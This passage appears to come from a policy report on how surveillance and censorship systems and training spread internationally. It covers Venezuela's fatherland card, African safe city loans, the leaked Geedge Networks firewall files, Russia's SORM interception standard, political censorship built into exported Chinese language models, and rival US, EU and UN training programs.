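A visit to China changed what Venezuelan officials wanted, according to a witness in a November 2018 Reuters report by Angus Berwick. In 2008, President Hugo Chávez sent justice ministry officials to Shenzhen to learn about China's national identity card. Chávez wanted to give identity documents to millions of Venezuelans who had none and could not easily vote or open a bank account.

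At ZTE's headquarters, the delegation learned how a smart card connected to large databases could help a government track people's finances, health and political activity. Anthony Daquin, a technical adviser on the trip, told Berwick that "what we saw in China changed everything" and that the officials began to look for "citizen control". Daquin raised objections the following year. By his account, intelligence agents then detained and beat him, and he fled the country.

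The card appeared years later, under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. In 2017 the government hired ZTE to build a database and mobile payment system for the *carnet de la patria*, or fatherland card, as part of a $70 million national security project, according to contracts Berwick reviewed. By late 2018 about 18 million people, more than half the population, had a card. The database could record income, property, medical history, state benefits, social media accounts, party membership and whether a person had voted. ZTE employees worked inside the state telecommunications company that ran the database, according to its current and former employees.

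Venezuela's government increasingly tied the card to subsidized food and other benefits during a severe economic crisis. At the 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up stands near polling places for voters to scan their cards in the hope of a reward. Nobody could see how a person had voted, but voters who needed the food might not have trusted that their ballots were secret. The head of ZTE's Venezuelan unit confirmed that the company had sold the servers and was developing the payment application. He said ZTE had no role in collecting or using the data and was "just developing our market".

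This case offers evidence for all four links between a course and a regime. Officials saw a practice, at least some of them came to want it, their state adopted a system that resembled it, and the authorities used that system to pressure voters. The evidence is weakest for the second link, acceptance, because it depends on one man who had good reason to be angry with the government. Nine years passed between the visit and the ZTE contract, and the president who sent the delegation had died by then.

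In 2004 a pro-government legislator in Venezuela published the names of people who had signed a petition for a vote to remove Chávez, and officials used the list to deny them jobs and services. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues later estimated that people on the list lost about 5% of their earnings. The Venezuelan government had therefore already used a database to punish people before its delegation visited Shenzhen, and the visit can at most have given it a better one.

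### Surveillance before the cameras

African governments also inherited methods of watching their citizens. Each of the eight country chapters in *Digital Surveillance in Africa*, to which Roberts also contributed, begins with the history of surveillance under colonial rule and after independence.

From about 1920, British officials in Kenya required African men to carry the *kipande*, a registration paper with their fingerprints and work record, which many wore in a metal case around the neck. An employer or police officer could use it to find a man who had left his job without permission. In Mauritius, an 1867 law made former indentured workers from India carry a ticket with their photograph, and police arrested thousands for failing to show one. Both systems registered a whole group so that the police could identify any member on demand.

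Independent governments kept much of this machinery, including police branches that monitored political activity. Any claim about Chinese influence should therefore compare a country that has a new safe city with the same country using informers, paper files and identity checks. The cameras made existing surveillance faster and much larger in scale. A police chief who runs a face search without a warrant may be following habits that predate the People's Republic of China.

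### Contracts that stalled and cameras that failed

Many surveillance systems never work as well as their sellers or critics describe. One example is in Nigeria, the biggest spender in the IDS report. In 2010 it gave ZTE a $470 million contract for a national public security network, with cameras in Abuja and Lagos. The amount is so close to the report's figure for Nigeria that the contract probably accounts for most of it. Many of the cameras soon stopped working, but Nigeria still had to repay the Chinese loan for the project. In 2023, after the campaign group SERAP sued, a federal court ordered the government to explain how it had spent the money. Ranking countries by spending would therefore put one of the least effective systems at the top.

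Critics accused Zambia's home affairs ministry of choosing ZTE for a safe city project although other bidders were cheaper, and the ministry canceled the contract in September 2013, before the project began. AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project* identifies Edgar Lungu as the minister who referred the matter to the anti-corruption authorities. The project was revived with new financing in 2016, when Lungu was president, and a year later the government borrowed another $78.6 million for it from the British branch of Citibank, an American bank.

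In 2019 Serbia's interior minister announced a plan for 1,000 Huawei cameras with facial recognition in Belgrade. The data protection commissioner found that the ministry's risk assessment did not meet the law's requirements, and campaigners mapped the cameras and published their locations. In 2021 and again in 2022, the government withdrew draft laws that would have authorized biometric surveillance. The cameras stayed up, however, and in December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence officers had also used Israeli phone-cracking equipment and homemade spyware against journalists and activists.

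Tajikistan, a closed autocracy in Central Asia, bought a much smaller system of 855 cameras, many of them for monitoring traffic. AidData puts its cost at $22 million, nearly all of it borrowed from China's Export-Import Bank. The government expected to repay the loans from traffic fines, which gave it a strong reason to point cameras at drivers. This would not prevent the authorities from searching the same footage for a critic, and with so little independent journalism in the country, such a search might never become public.

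### Which cases get told

Country studies can trace a sequence of events that statistics miss. The reporting on Uganda follows events from a failed hacking attempt to a request for help, a break-in and arrests, whereas regression estimates could at best show that repression rose after a purchase. The reporting also shows who supplied each part, including the Israeli spyware in Kampala.

Case studies are a biased sample because researchers and journalists choose cases where something went wrong. Uganda appears in nearly every account, while nobody investigates a town that uses Huawei cameras to clear traffic jams. If a hundred cities had such systems and five misused them, the published cases might all come from those five. The IDS project reduces this problem by covering every system of a given type in 11 countries, but these are only a fifth of the continent's countries and the researchers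 did not pick them at random.

*The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) separates worries based on documented abuse from those based on assumptions about China. The Ugandan police's statement about the 2020 protests and the Patriotic Front's Facebook post support worries of the first kind. Worries based on the placement of cameras in Mozambique are closer to the second. The accounts of the Journal's unnamed officials fall somewhere between, because the officials had direct knowledge and could have lost their jobs or worse by speaking openly, but outsiders can't question them or judge their motives.

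DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) argues that studies focus too much on China's ambitions and neglect local demand, and uses Kenya as its main example. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* (Hicks, 2022), a literature review, reports that nearly every study identified the quality of a country's governance as the main influence on whether it used the technology for repression. Hicks found no reports of Chinese state pressure to buy the technology, and some officials said they had felt no pressure.

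Those officials might not admit to being pressured, and the unsolicited bid in Mauritius shows that a seller can create demand without pressuring anyone. *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (Woodhams, 2019) describes the accusations against Huawei but also Western companies' sales of spyware to African governments, which have caused less alarm about the export of a political system.

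## Contracts, leaks and technical tests of digital infrastructure

A government can change how its police and phone companies work by buying a system, without sending anyone for training. The purchase may come with a loan, software with settings chosen in another country, and technicians who know how to run it. Contracts, leaked company files and measurements of live networks are more direct evidence of these than interviews, but they reveal more about the equipment than about the people who decide how to use it.

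### A loan that outlasted its cameras

Nigeria is still repaying the loan for the ZTE security network whose cameras soon stopped working. Its Debt Management Office, which publishes the terms of the country's Chinese loans, lists $399.5 million from China's Export-Import Bank for the project, or 85% of the contract price. The loan has an interest rate of 2.5% and runs for 20 years from 2010, with no principal due in the first seven. The government had to provide the other $70.5 million itself.

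With this kind of loan, the Chinese bank usually pays the Chinese contractor directly, and the borrower receives equipment and a debt. ADF quotes the IDS researchers as saying that safe city loans in Africa are conditional on buying Chinese technology and services. Once it had drawn the full amount, Nigeria owed about $10 million a year in interest. Equal repayments of principal over the loan's last 13 years would add about $31 million a year, whether or not the cameras work.

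Such a debt could influence policing, as Tajikistan's plan to repay its camera loan from traffic fines suggests. But owing money does not oblige a government to watch anyone, and Nigeria let its network decay while the debt remained. Loan terms therefore explain a country's choice of supplier much better than they explain what its police do.

Secrecy clauses have a clearer effect on oversight. In *How China Lends* (2021), Anna Gelpern and colleagues examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries, covering all kinds of public projects. Every contract in the sample signed after 2014 contained or referred to a confidentiality clause. Legislators who can't read a contract can't object to its terms, such as who may hold the data or how long the supplier's staff will stay. Most of the contracts also let the lender demand early repayment after a major change in the borrower's laws or policies.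 It is unclear whether a privacy law that shut down a camera network would count as such a change, but the risk might deter a finance minister from supporting one.

Software can constrain the buyer in ways the contract doesn't mention. Suppose a vendor delivers a police platform that keeps footage for 90 days, lets every officer search for faces, and stores face data in a format that only its own software can read. Parliament then passes a law that limits storage to 30 days and requires a supervisor to approve each search. The police can change the storage period in a menu, but the approval step needs new code from the vendor. Switching suppliers would mean processing every photograph again. The police would be tempted to ask for an exemption, even though no one taught them that a supervisor's approval is unnecessary.

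### What Geedge Networks sold

The best view inside such a supplier comes from documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet filtering systems. Fang Binxing, an engineer often described as the father of China's national internet censorship system, the "Great Firewall", co-founded the company in 2018. In September 2025 a coalition of journalists and campaign groups published findings from more than 100,000 of Geedge's internal documents, and two days later a hacktivist group put the files online. *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu, 2025) puts the release at about 600 gigabytes, of which 500 are one archive of software packages. The rest includes source code, work logs and messages from Geedge and from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that supplied many of the company's engineers.

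InterSecLab, a research group that analyzed the leaked files, identified Geedge's government clients in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one more country it could not name. Geedge also worked on censorship inside China. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) describes minutes of a July 2024 meeting in Xinjiang that record plans to stop residents from getting around the firewall.

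Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, uses deep packet inspection. Data crosses the internet in packets, each with an address and some contents. An ordinary router needs only the address to pass a packet on. Inspection equipment also examines the contents or, if encryption hides them, the name of the site and the pattern of the traffic. It can then record the connection, slow it down or cut it off. Like the facial recognition in a safe city system, this raises the question of who may search for whom, and with whose permission.

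Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) reports that the system sold to Myanmar's military government can track an individual's internet traffic and locate a phone through the cell tower it is using. OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* quotes a longer list of functions from InterSecLab, including analyzing traffic around a protest, giving users reputation scores and infecting them with malware. The files are good evidence that Geedge built or offered these functions, but clients may not have switched on every function they bought.

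### Two days of training and years of support

The Myanmar files document one sale from the demonstration to the first blocked connections. Geedge technicians arrived in mid-2022, inspected the state phone company's network and installed a trial system at the National Cyber Security Center. They trained the center's engineers for two days on the system's design, rules, logs and reports, and on how to block virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt users' traffic and help them get around censorship. Over the next few months, the technicians demonstrated how to block 12 VPNs, slow down YouTube and control voice calls on the messaging app Viber.

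The ministry bought software licenses in April 2024, and users across the country found VPNs blocked from the end of May. By then, at least 13 telecommunications companies had the equipment in 26 data centers. Staff at the cyber security center control the equipment from command centers in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw. Justice For Myanmar's experts think the management network they use is separate from the internet.

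This training was much shorter than a Commerce Ministry seminar and far more practical, because the trainees went on to operate the equipment they had learned on. Support lasted longer than the training. Geedge offered a three-year warranty with monthly updates and visiting technicians, after which the client ministry was expected to buy a package that included two resident engineers. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes job advertisements for postings of three to six months in Pakistan, Malaysia, Bahrain, Algeria and India.

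Licensing may also tie clients to the company. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge used Sentinel, a product from a subsidiary of the French company Thales, to limit how long clients could access its software. Thales responded that Geedge's software does not need Sentinel to function. Myanmar's documents describe "long-term authorization", so its licenses may have been less restrictive than others.

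The system still depended on people in Myanmar. In April 2024 technicians at Mytel, a phone company partly owned by the military, tried to fix a network fault by disconnecting some links from the Geedge equipment. This disrupted control of the company's traffic, and officials from the cyber security center came to Mytel's premises the next day.

### Who chose what to block

Clients set their own rules. Tong and Cai describe an interface through which local staff choose which VPNs to allow or block, and Geedge's engineers demonstrated control of Viber calls at the cyber security center's request. Myanmar's military did not learn censorship from Geedge, since internet providers cut connections on its orders on the day of the February 2021 coup, more than a year before the trial.

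Geedge also gave the Myanmar authorities a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the messaging app Signal. This is the leak's clearest example of a norm spreading with a product, because the supplier was proposing what a government should forbid, although its staff may have based the list on the client's earlier requests. The company keeps a database of VPN servers found through all its deployments, so a server that officials identify in one country can soon appear on block lists in another without anyone there having decided that it was a threat.

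Tong and Cai argue that governments adopting the system align their idea of normal internet governance with Beijing's. The files support a narrower conclusion, that the system makes certain kinds of blocking routine. Tong and Cai acknowledge that the files contain no explicit orders from the Chinese state and little about prices or contract terms. They also found no direct evidence that Myanmar's authorities had used Geedge's technology to target activists or journalists. Justice For Myanmar believes the system helps the military find and arrest its opponents. It plainly could, but only its use for blocking has been proven.

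Pakistan is a useful comparison because it changed suppliers. According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), the country installed its first national firewall in 2018 with technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Sandvine later pulled out, and a new version used technology from the Chinese company Geedge from 2023, with components from Niagara Networks of the United States and from Thales. Western companies therefore helped with both versions. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* reports that Pakistan now blocks about 650,000 web links. The change of supplier may have made the filtering more effective, but it can't explain why Pakistan filters, because the government wanted a firewall before it had a Chinese one.

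### Checking the leaked files

Leaked files can be fake, altered or misread, so outside checks matter. Justice For Myanmar named Geedge as a supplier to the military in June 2024, over a year before the files were released publicly. It later obtained a draft 2023 contract for a "secure web gateway" from a second source, and Wu's inventory of the leak includes a draft with a matching description, dated March 2023. Amnesty International compared the files on Pakistan with commercial trade databases, which recorded shipments by several of the firewall's suppliers.

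The strongest check came from the source code. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built the program from the leaked code and ran it. They found that its quirks, such as unusual ways of generating random numbers and reading packets, also appeared in parts of the Great Firewall. To fake the leak, someone would have had to write a working firewall with the same quirks. Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, notes that the code matched only one of the three known systems that send false address replies, so Geedge is one supplier among several. Ablove, Walker and colleagues also found the code fragile. In one case, updating a database of apps made a core program restart.

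*Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the leak and tried to reach them from China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria. It found 298,955 blocked names missing from two standard lists used in censorship research.

This result is very useful to people who study censorship but less informative about Geedge's foreign clients. The table compares the leaked names with Tranco, a list of the million most popular sites.

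| Place of test | Leaked names blocked | Popular sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 218,339 (3.2%) | 7,821 (0.8%) |
| Pakistan | 113,796 (1.6%) | 19,406 (1.9%) |
| Myanmar | 3,131 (0.05%) | 1,713 (0.17%) |
| Algeria | 299 (0.004%) | 86 (0.009%) |

In China, a leaked domain name was about four times as likely to be blocked as a popular site, while elsewhere it was less likely to be blocked than a popular site. The files are therefore closely connected with Chinese censorship, but a name's appearance in them does not predict that Pakistan or Myanmar will block it. Sheffey and colleagues explain that the leak contains few actual block lists because those belong to customers. Many of the names come from lists that researchers used or from traffic that the equipment had recorded.

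Some companies dispute the findings. Frontiir, a Myanmar internet provider with British, Norwegian and Danish state investment, denies having Geedge equipment. Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab consider the denial false because the leak includes a diagram of the equipment in Frontiir's Yangon data center. The diagram could show a plan that nobody carried out, although a July 2024 document records that installation at the providers was complete. Inspecting the data center would show whether the equipment is there.

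### Finding inspection equipment from outside

There have been no leaks from most countries, so researchers send test traffic through their networks to detect equipment that inspects it. In 2021 Valentin Weber and Vasilis Ververis found Huawei equipment of this kind in 72 countries and evidence that operators used it for censorship in at least 18.

The other 54 countries, three quarters of the total, may have censorship that the researchers missed, or none. Phone companies also use this equipment to stop attacks, give priority to some kinds of traffic and manage data plans. Where there is censorship, a different device may be doing it. In 2017 the Open Observatory of Network Interference, which collects censorship tests from volunteers, found that replies to requests for blocked sites in Cuba pointed to Huawei equipment, but it could not tell whether that equipment did the blocking.

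The easiest way to identify a blocking device is to request a forbidden site, because the device may return a warning page with a company logo or a line of code that names the product. This method is becoming less useful. *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities* (Xue, Huremagic and colleagues, 2025) reports that blocking with vendor-labeled pages has fallen by more than 85% in six years. Devices cannot insert these pages into encrypted websites, and after several scandals many vendors prefer their devices to drop connections silently.

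Xue and colleagues instead identify a device by how it reads traffic. If a tester splits a request for a banned site into 50 pieces, a device that can hold only 40 pieces at once can't reassemble the request and lets it through, while a device that can hold 100 blocks it. Internet standards leave many such details open, so each manufacturer makes its own choices. Between 20 and 40 well-chosen tests are enough to tell many products apart. Xue and colleagues used this method to recognize Iran's national firewall and the commercial product FortiGate, and found that some national censorship systems contain several kinds of device.

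A fingerprint identifies the product but not the customer's policy, since two countries can load different block lists onto identical machines. The method also detects a device only when it blocks a request, so it misses devices that only record who visits which site, a use that may be more dangerous for a dissident. Such surveys are therefore better at finding censorship than surveillance, and the 72-country figure is the number of countries where surveillance through Huawei equipment is possible.

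### Russia's interception standard

Russia, like China, is a source of state-designed surveillance infrastructure. Since the 1990s it has required phone and internet companies to install, at their own expense, equipment that meets a standard called SORM, a Russian abbreviation for "system for operative investigative activities". The equipment gives the FSB, the domestic security service, a direct connection to the company's network.

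In Europe, a phone company usually receives a legal order, starts the interception itself and passes on the calls. Its lawyers can reject a faulty order, and its records show how many people the police tapped. Under Russia's SORM system, an FSB officer needs a court order but does not have to show it to the company, which can't see whom the officer is listening to. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this direct access made the system particularly prone to abuse, and ruled that Russian law violated the right to privacy.

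The American security company Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had very likely based their national surveillance on SORM, Russia's interception standard. Adopting such a standard is stronger evidence that a norm has spread than buying a camera, because the state legally requires every operator to comply and the technical design excludes outside checks. But these countries' security services all grew out of the Soviet KGB, so they probably found the idea familiar. Russian suppliers and a common technical language also made SORM the easiest model to copy.

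Governments can build similar systems without Russia. Pakistan requires mobile companies to install an interception system as a condition of their licenses, according to Amnesty International's *Shadows of control*. The system uses German technology and an Emirati company's monitoring centers. It gives the armed forces and the intelligence service access to customers' calls, messages and browsing records, and can cover more than four million people at a time. Pakistani law requires warrants, but Amnesty International says the authorities often ignore this. Kazakhstan has both Russian-style interception and a contract with Geedge, which suggests its government acquires tools from whoever sells them.

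### Censorship inside exported language models

Chinese AI companies also export language models, which can have restrictions built into the software, as Basu warned. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so companies have a legal reason to include such restrictions.

Tests have found that Chinese AI models are restricted in how they answer questions about Chinese politics. When the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere such questions, the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The two sources agree, but the academic comparison is more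 neutral because the center works for a government that competes with China in AI.

Running a model abroad removes only some of the censorship. A company that offers a model through its own app can add a filter that deletes an answer before the user reads it. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own computers without the app's filter, but refusals learned in training remain in the parameters.

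A recipient can retrain a model to remove its censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a modified version of DeepSeek's R1. Its staff had identified about 300 topics that the Chinese authorities censor and trained the model on 40,000 prompts with factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new version answered sensitive questions fully and reasoned as well as the original.

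Can Rager, Chris Wendler and colleagues then tested a smaller Perplexity model that had received the same treatment, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). It resisted censorship at full precision, but refusals in line with the Party's position returned in a compressed version, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. A ministry or university with little money is especially likely to use a compressed model and may not think to test it again.

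The smaller model also began as Meta's Llama, an American model, which DeepSeek then trained on R1's answers. Restrictions can therefore pass from a Chinese model to a foreign one through training data, and a buyer who checks only where a model was first built could overlook them.

Refusals are easier to remove from a model than omissions, because a developer can correct an omission only after noticing it. Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but it is less obvious when a fluent answer leaves out a massacre. A government that adapts a Chinese model to answer tax questions has little reason to ask it about Tiananmen Square.

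These tests mostly concern China's own politics and cover models released by 2025. They show that a model can protect Beijing's reputation abroad, but not that it would protect the government that installs it. A president who wants a chatbot to avoid discussing a stolen election would probably have to train it to do so, and could do the same with an American open-weight model.

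## Rival programs from the United States, Europe and the United Nations

The United States, the European Union and several UN agencies also train foreign officials, so a government that wants help with AI has alternatives to China. Supporters of these programs usually claim that they spread rights-based norms. The table compares two American programs with those of the EU and the UN, using the same questions asked earlier about China's programs. The European column covers both Global Gateway, the EU's foreign investment plan, and the police courses that other EU bodies run.

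| | US partnership (2024) | US export program (2025 on) | European Union | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Over $100 million pledged with eight companies | Financing decided deal by deal | €306 billion for all Global Gateway sectors by October 2025 | No total announced for the new network |
| Places | Developing countries | Any approved market | Mainly developing countries; police courses in North Africa and the Balkans | 19 countries in the network; judges in over 165 |
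| Who is trained | Developers, students, some officials | Optional, usually the buyer's staff | Regulators and police, separately | Officials, researchers, judges |
| Teaching on rights | A stated aim | Not required | Central for regulators; police slides stressed technique | Part of the course for judges |
| Conditions on use | Companies' terms of service | Export licenses and security checks | Export licenses; weak human rights checks on aid | None binding |
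| Link to sales | Credits for the companies' products | The main purpose | European firms benefit from many projects | Indirect |
| Evidence of results | None published | Too early | None on how police used the training | Counts of people and countries |

### American training in rights

In September 2024 the State Department and eight technology companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. The U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024) lists the partnership's aims as wider access to computing power, technical training, and more local data. The department planned to spend $10 million on the partnership and $23 million on related programs, if Congress provided the money. More than $12 million of the $23 million was for projects that used AI to promote democracy and human rights.

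The companies mostly offered their own products. Amazon pledged $10 million in cloud credits, OpenAI $1 million in credits and Anthropic up to $1 million in access to its Claude models, while Meta promised to teach small businesses and governments to use its Llama models. A ministry can spend Amazon's credits only with Amazon, and its engineers will know Amazon's system best when the credits run out. In its bulletin on the launch, the U.S. Department of State said that making AI more inclusive "is not an act of generosity" and served the interests of American firms.

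A smaller project came much closer to teaching norms. The U.S. Department of State's *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI* offered up to $3 million over three years to an organization that would train officials to write national AI policies and laws. The training had to promote human rights, and the organization could also carry out human rights assessments of AI systems. The project was to cover 12 to 24 priority countries, so an even split of the full amount would have given each $125,000 to $250,000 over the three years. It is unclear whether the department awarded the money.

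The Countering PRC Influence Fund paid for the project, and the first part of the project's overall goal was to demonstrate "visible U.S. leadership on AI at United Nations institutions". One proposed measure of success was the number of civil society groups whose advocacy at the UN matched American policy preferences. Basu's criticism that China combines training with a search for diplomatic support therefore applies here too.

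Half of the American project, however, was meant to train people outside government, including activists and academics, to argue with their own legislatures. The published Chinese course files and workshop speeches contain nothing similar. Officials who learn about human rights assessments can ignore them more easily if nobody in their country knows enough to ask for one.

The project's indicators would have measured most of the steps between a training course and a regime. They would have counted people trained, people who showed better knowledge, and laws or policies that governments drafted, adopted or implemented with American help. None would have measured how police used AI afterward, so a country could have met every target even if its police ignored a good AI law.

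### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025, and by March it had canceled over 80% of the programs of USAID, its main development agency. The State Department took over the remaining programs in July. A flyer from the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI had set a deadline of January 31, 2025, for expressions of interest, eleven days after President Trump returned to office. The partnership appears to have announced no awards or results since then, although the companies in it still run their own training.

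On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations. They included the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which matches countries that need cybersecurity training with donors and instructors. Both continue without the United States. According to Basu, the State Department has also lost cyber diplomacy staff and money, and the civil society groups it funded to counter Chinese proposals at international bodies have less capacity to do so. The American withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect at the end of December 2026.

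The United States still funds training abroad, but the purpose has changed. In June 2026 the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, its AI supply chain partnership. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports a commitment of $50 million in foreign assistance and a workforce program with Stanford University. More than 20 countries now support the partnership, including Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands.

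At the same summit, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected global rules for AI and proposed "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He considers a country sovereign if its people can contribute to new technology, even if it doesn't control every layer of the technology it uses. Neither his version of sovereignty nor China's protects citizens against police searches. China objects to outsiders judging how a government uses AI, while Helberg objects to governments restricting the companies that make it.

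### Selling the American technology stack

The most active American program now promotes AI exports. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The groups submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department named the first 33 groups on November 16, 2026. The program is now called American SI Exports because the administration calls AI "Super Intelligence".

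American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign governments from what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu". Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a complete package.

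The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for the first round. Companies had to describe their privacy and security measures and show that no firm from a "country of concern" owned key parts of the package. Training for the buyer's staff was optional. Officials would weigh national security, including who might use the product and for what, but the rules contain no human rights test and do not require a buyer to have a privacy law or to let a court review searches.

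A rights test would have been hard to apply at this stage because applicants did not have to name a buyer. Officials examine a particular customer later, if the product needs an export license. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has told licensing officers to consider human rights in most of these reviews, but ordinary software often needs no license. The listed applications include defense and government administration, so a police analysis platform could qualify.

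Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt said the program would help build the world's AI on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration. The call for proposals specifies the technology and the cybersecurity standards but not the values. A buyer in a country with weak courts could therefore be well protected from hackers but have no protection from the country's interior ministry.

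Some American chip sales are going to governments with few limits on their power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a separate agreement in November that allows exports worth tens of billions of dollars. Qatar is a hereditary monarchy with a Polity score of -10, the lowest on the scale. The trade does not export democratic institutions, though the chips may well be used to train medical models or serve foreign customers.

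Supporters reasonably answer that a government will buy AI from somebody, and that American courts, journalists and regulators can more easily investigate American suppliers. This argument is stronger where the buyer is choosing between American and Chinese systems, as in the markets the call for proposals favored, and weaker if the sale would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the program could become a way to approve deals companies would pursue without it. Counting the designated companies' exports would then overstate the program's effect, for much the same reason that selection distorts estimates of China's influence.

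### Europe's training for regulators and for police

The EU announced Global Gateway in December 2021 as a more democratic alternative to China's Belt and Road Initiative. Its target was €300 billion in investment by 2027, and the European Commission said in October 2025 that the program had reached €306 billion. This total covers energy, transport, health and education as well as digital projects, so it is a poor measure of AI spending. Much of it is private investment that the EU hopes to attract with its own money.

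Some of the digital projects teach rights-based norms directly. A digital alliance with Latin America and the Caribbean, which started in 2023 with €145 million, includes talks between regulators on data protection and AI. European officials have also held discussions with other governments on "human-centric" AI since 2021. These meetings are about how to limit the use of technology, a subject that the safe city seminars in China appear to leave out.

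A 2024 study by Oxfam and two European campaign networks found that 25 of 40 Global Gateway projects benefited at least one European company. The three groups oppose using aid to benefit companies, but their count shows that all the large sponsors link aid to sales, so such a link is not enough to identify a program that spreads repression.

Other parts of the EU were teaching surveillance at the same time. In November 2020 the campaign group Privacy International published documents, obtained from EU bodies through access-to-information requests, on training for police and border forces in North Africa and the Balkans. CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, provided much of this training. In April 2019 it taught members of Algeria's gendarmerie to investigate people online, including with "sock puppets" (accounts in invented names). A course in Bosnia and Herzegovina covered phone surveillance.

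Algeria was then in the middle of mass protests that had just forced out its president. Fake accounts later attacked the protest movement online, but Privacy International had no proof that the trainees ran them. Police can also use invented accounts for ordinary work, such as catching people who trade in child abuse images. As with many Chinese police courses, the evidence proves what the trainers taught and shows an obvious risk, but it does not establish what the trainees did next.

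The same documents covered equipment paid for by the EU's Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, which the EU set up to address the causes of migration. One project set aside €11.5 million for Niger to buy drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping center and a device that imitates a phone mast to identify nearby phones. If all of this arrived, the generals who overthrew Niger's elected president in July 2023 gained control of it, a risk that donors cannot remove by vetting the original government.

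Privacy International and five other groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In late 2022 the Ombudsman found that the European Commission could not show it had a coherent, structured way to assess the human rights effects of the fund's projects, and proposed a separate human rights assessment in future. The decision concerned the Commission's procedures, so it did not establish that anyone had been harmed. The Ombudsman's proposals are not binding.

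This finding counts against the claim that a sponsor's own norms determine what it teaches. EU members had privacy laws, independent courts and regulators, yet their police taught foreign officers much as police anywhere might. Police trainers know investigative techniques better than data protection law. The EU also wanted its neighbors to stop migrants, so it had a reason to make their police more effective quickly.

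### The UN network and its Fudan center

UN agencies could be more neutral teachers because they have no products to sell and no army to support. In Geneva on July 5, 2026, institutions from several continents launched a UN-backed network of AI training centers, the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). It has nearly 30 member centers and organizations in 19 countries. Institutions from Brazil, Germany, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam were among those that signed at the launch.

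The center that published this account is part of Fudan University in Shanghai and represents China in the network. It led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of operating rules, and it wants to build Chinese expertise into the network's design. Institutions from Senegal and India helped lead the preparations. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that a Chinese diplomat at the launch offered to help the network find more partners.

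Whoever drafts an organization's rules can shape it for years, for example by deciding who sets the agenda or approves a course. But the center has reason to emphasize its own role, and the operating rules may cover only meetings and membership. No joint curriculum has appeared yet, though 中国网 reports that the members plan to develop one, along with shared computing and data.

The Fudan center's courses suggest what it might contribute. It has developed training for middle- and senior-ranking officials from developing countries on AI ethics, safety, capacity-building and international cooperation, and its executive director taught at the Chinese government's October 2025 AI workshop. The center also names "smart society governance" as a future subject. That phrase could cover services for elderly people, police monitoring of a neighborhood, or both, and the lecture list would help show which.

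Governments want such training. Organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Demand attributed to developing countries often comes from their ministries.

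UNESCO trains people who can refuse a ministry's requests. Its program on AI and the rule of law has trained judges and other court staff in over 165 countries, according to ITU. The course toolkit includes a module on human rights and material on how courts can use AI. A judge who knows that facial recognition produces false matches is better prepared to question a police request. The training cannot help where police don't need a warrant or where the president can dismiss the judge.

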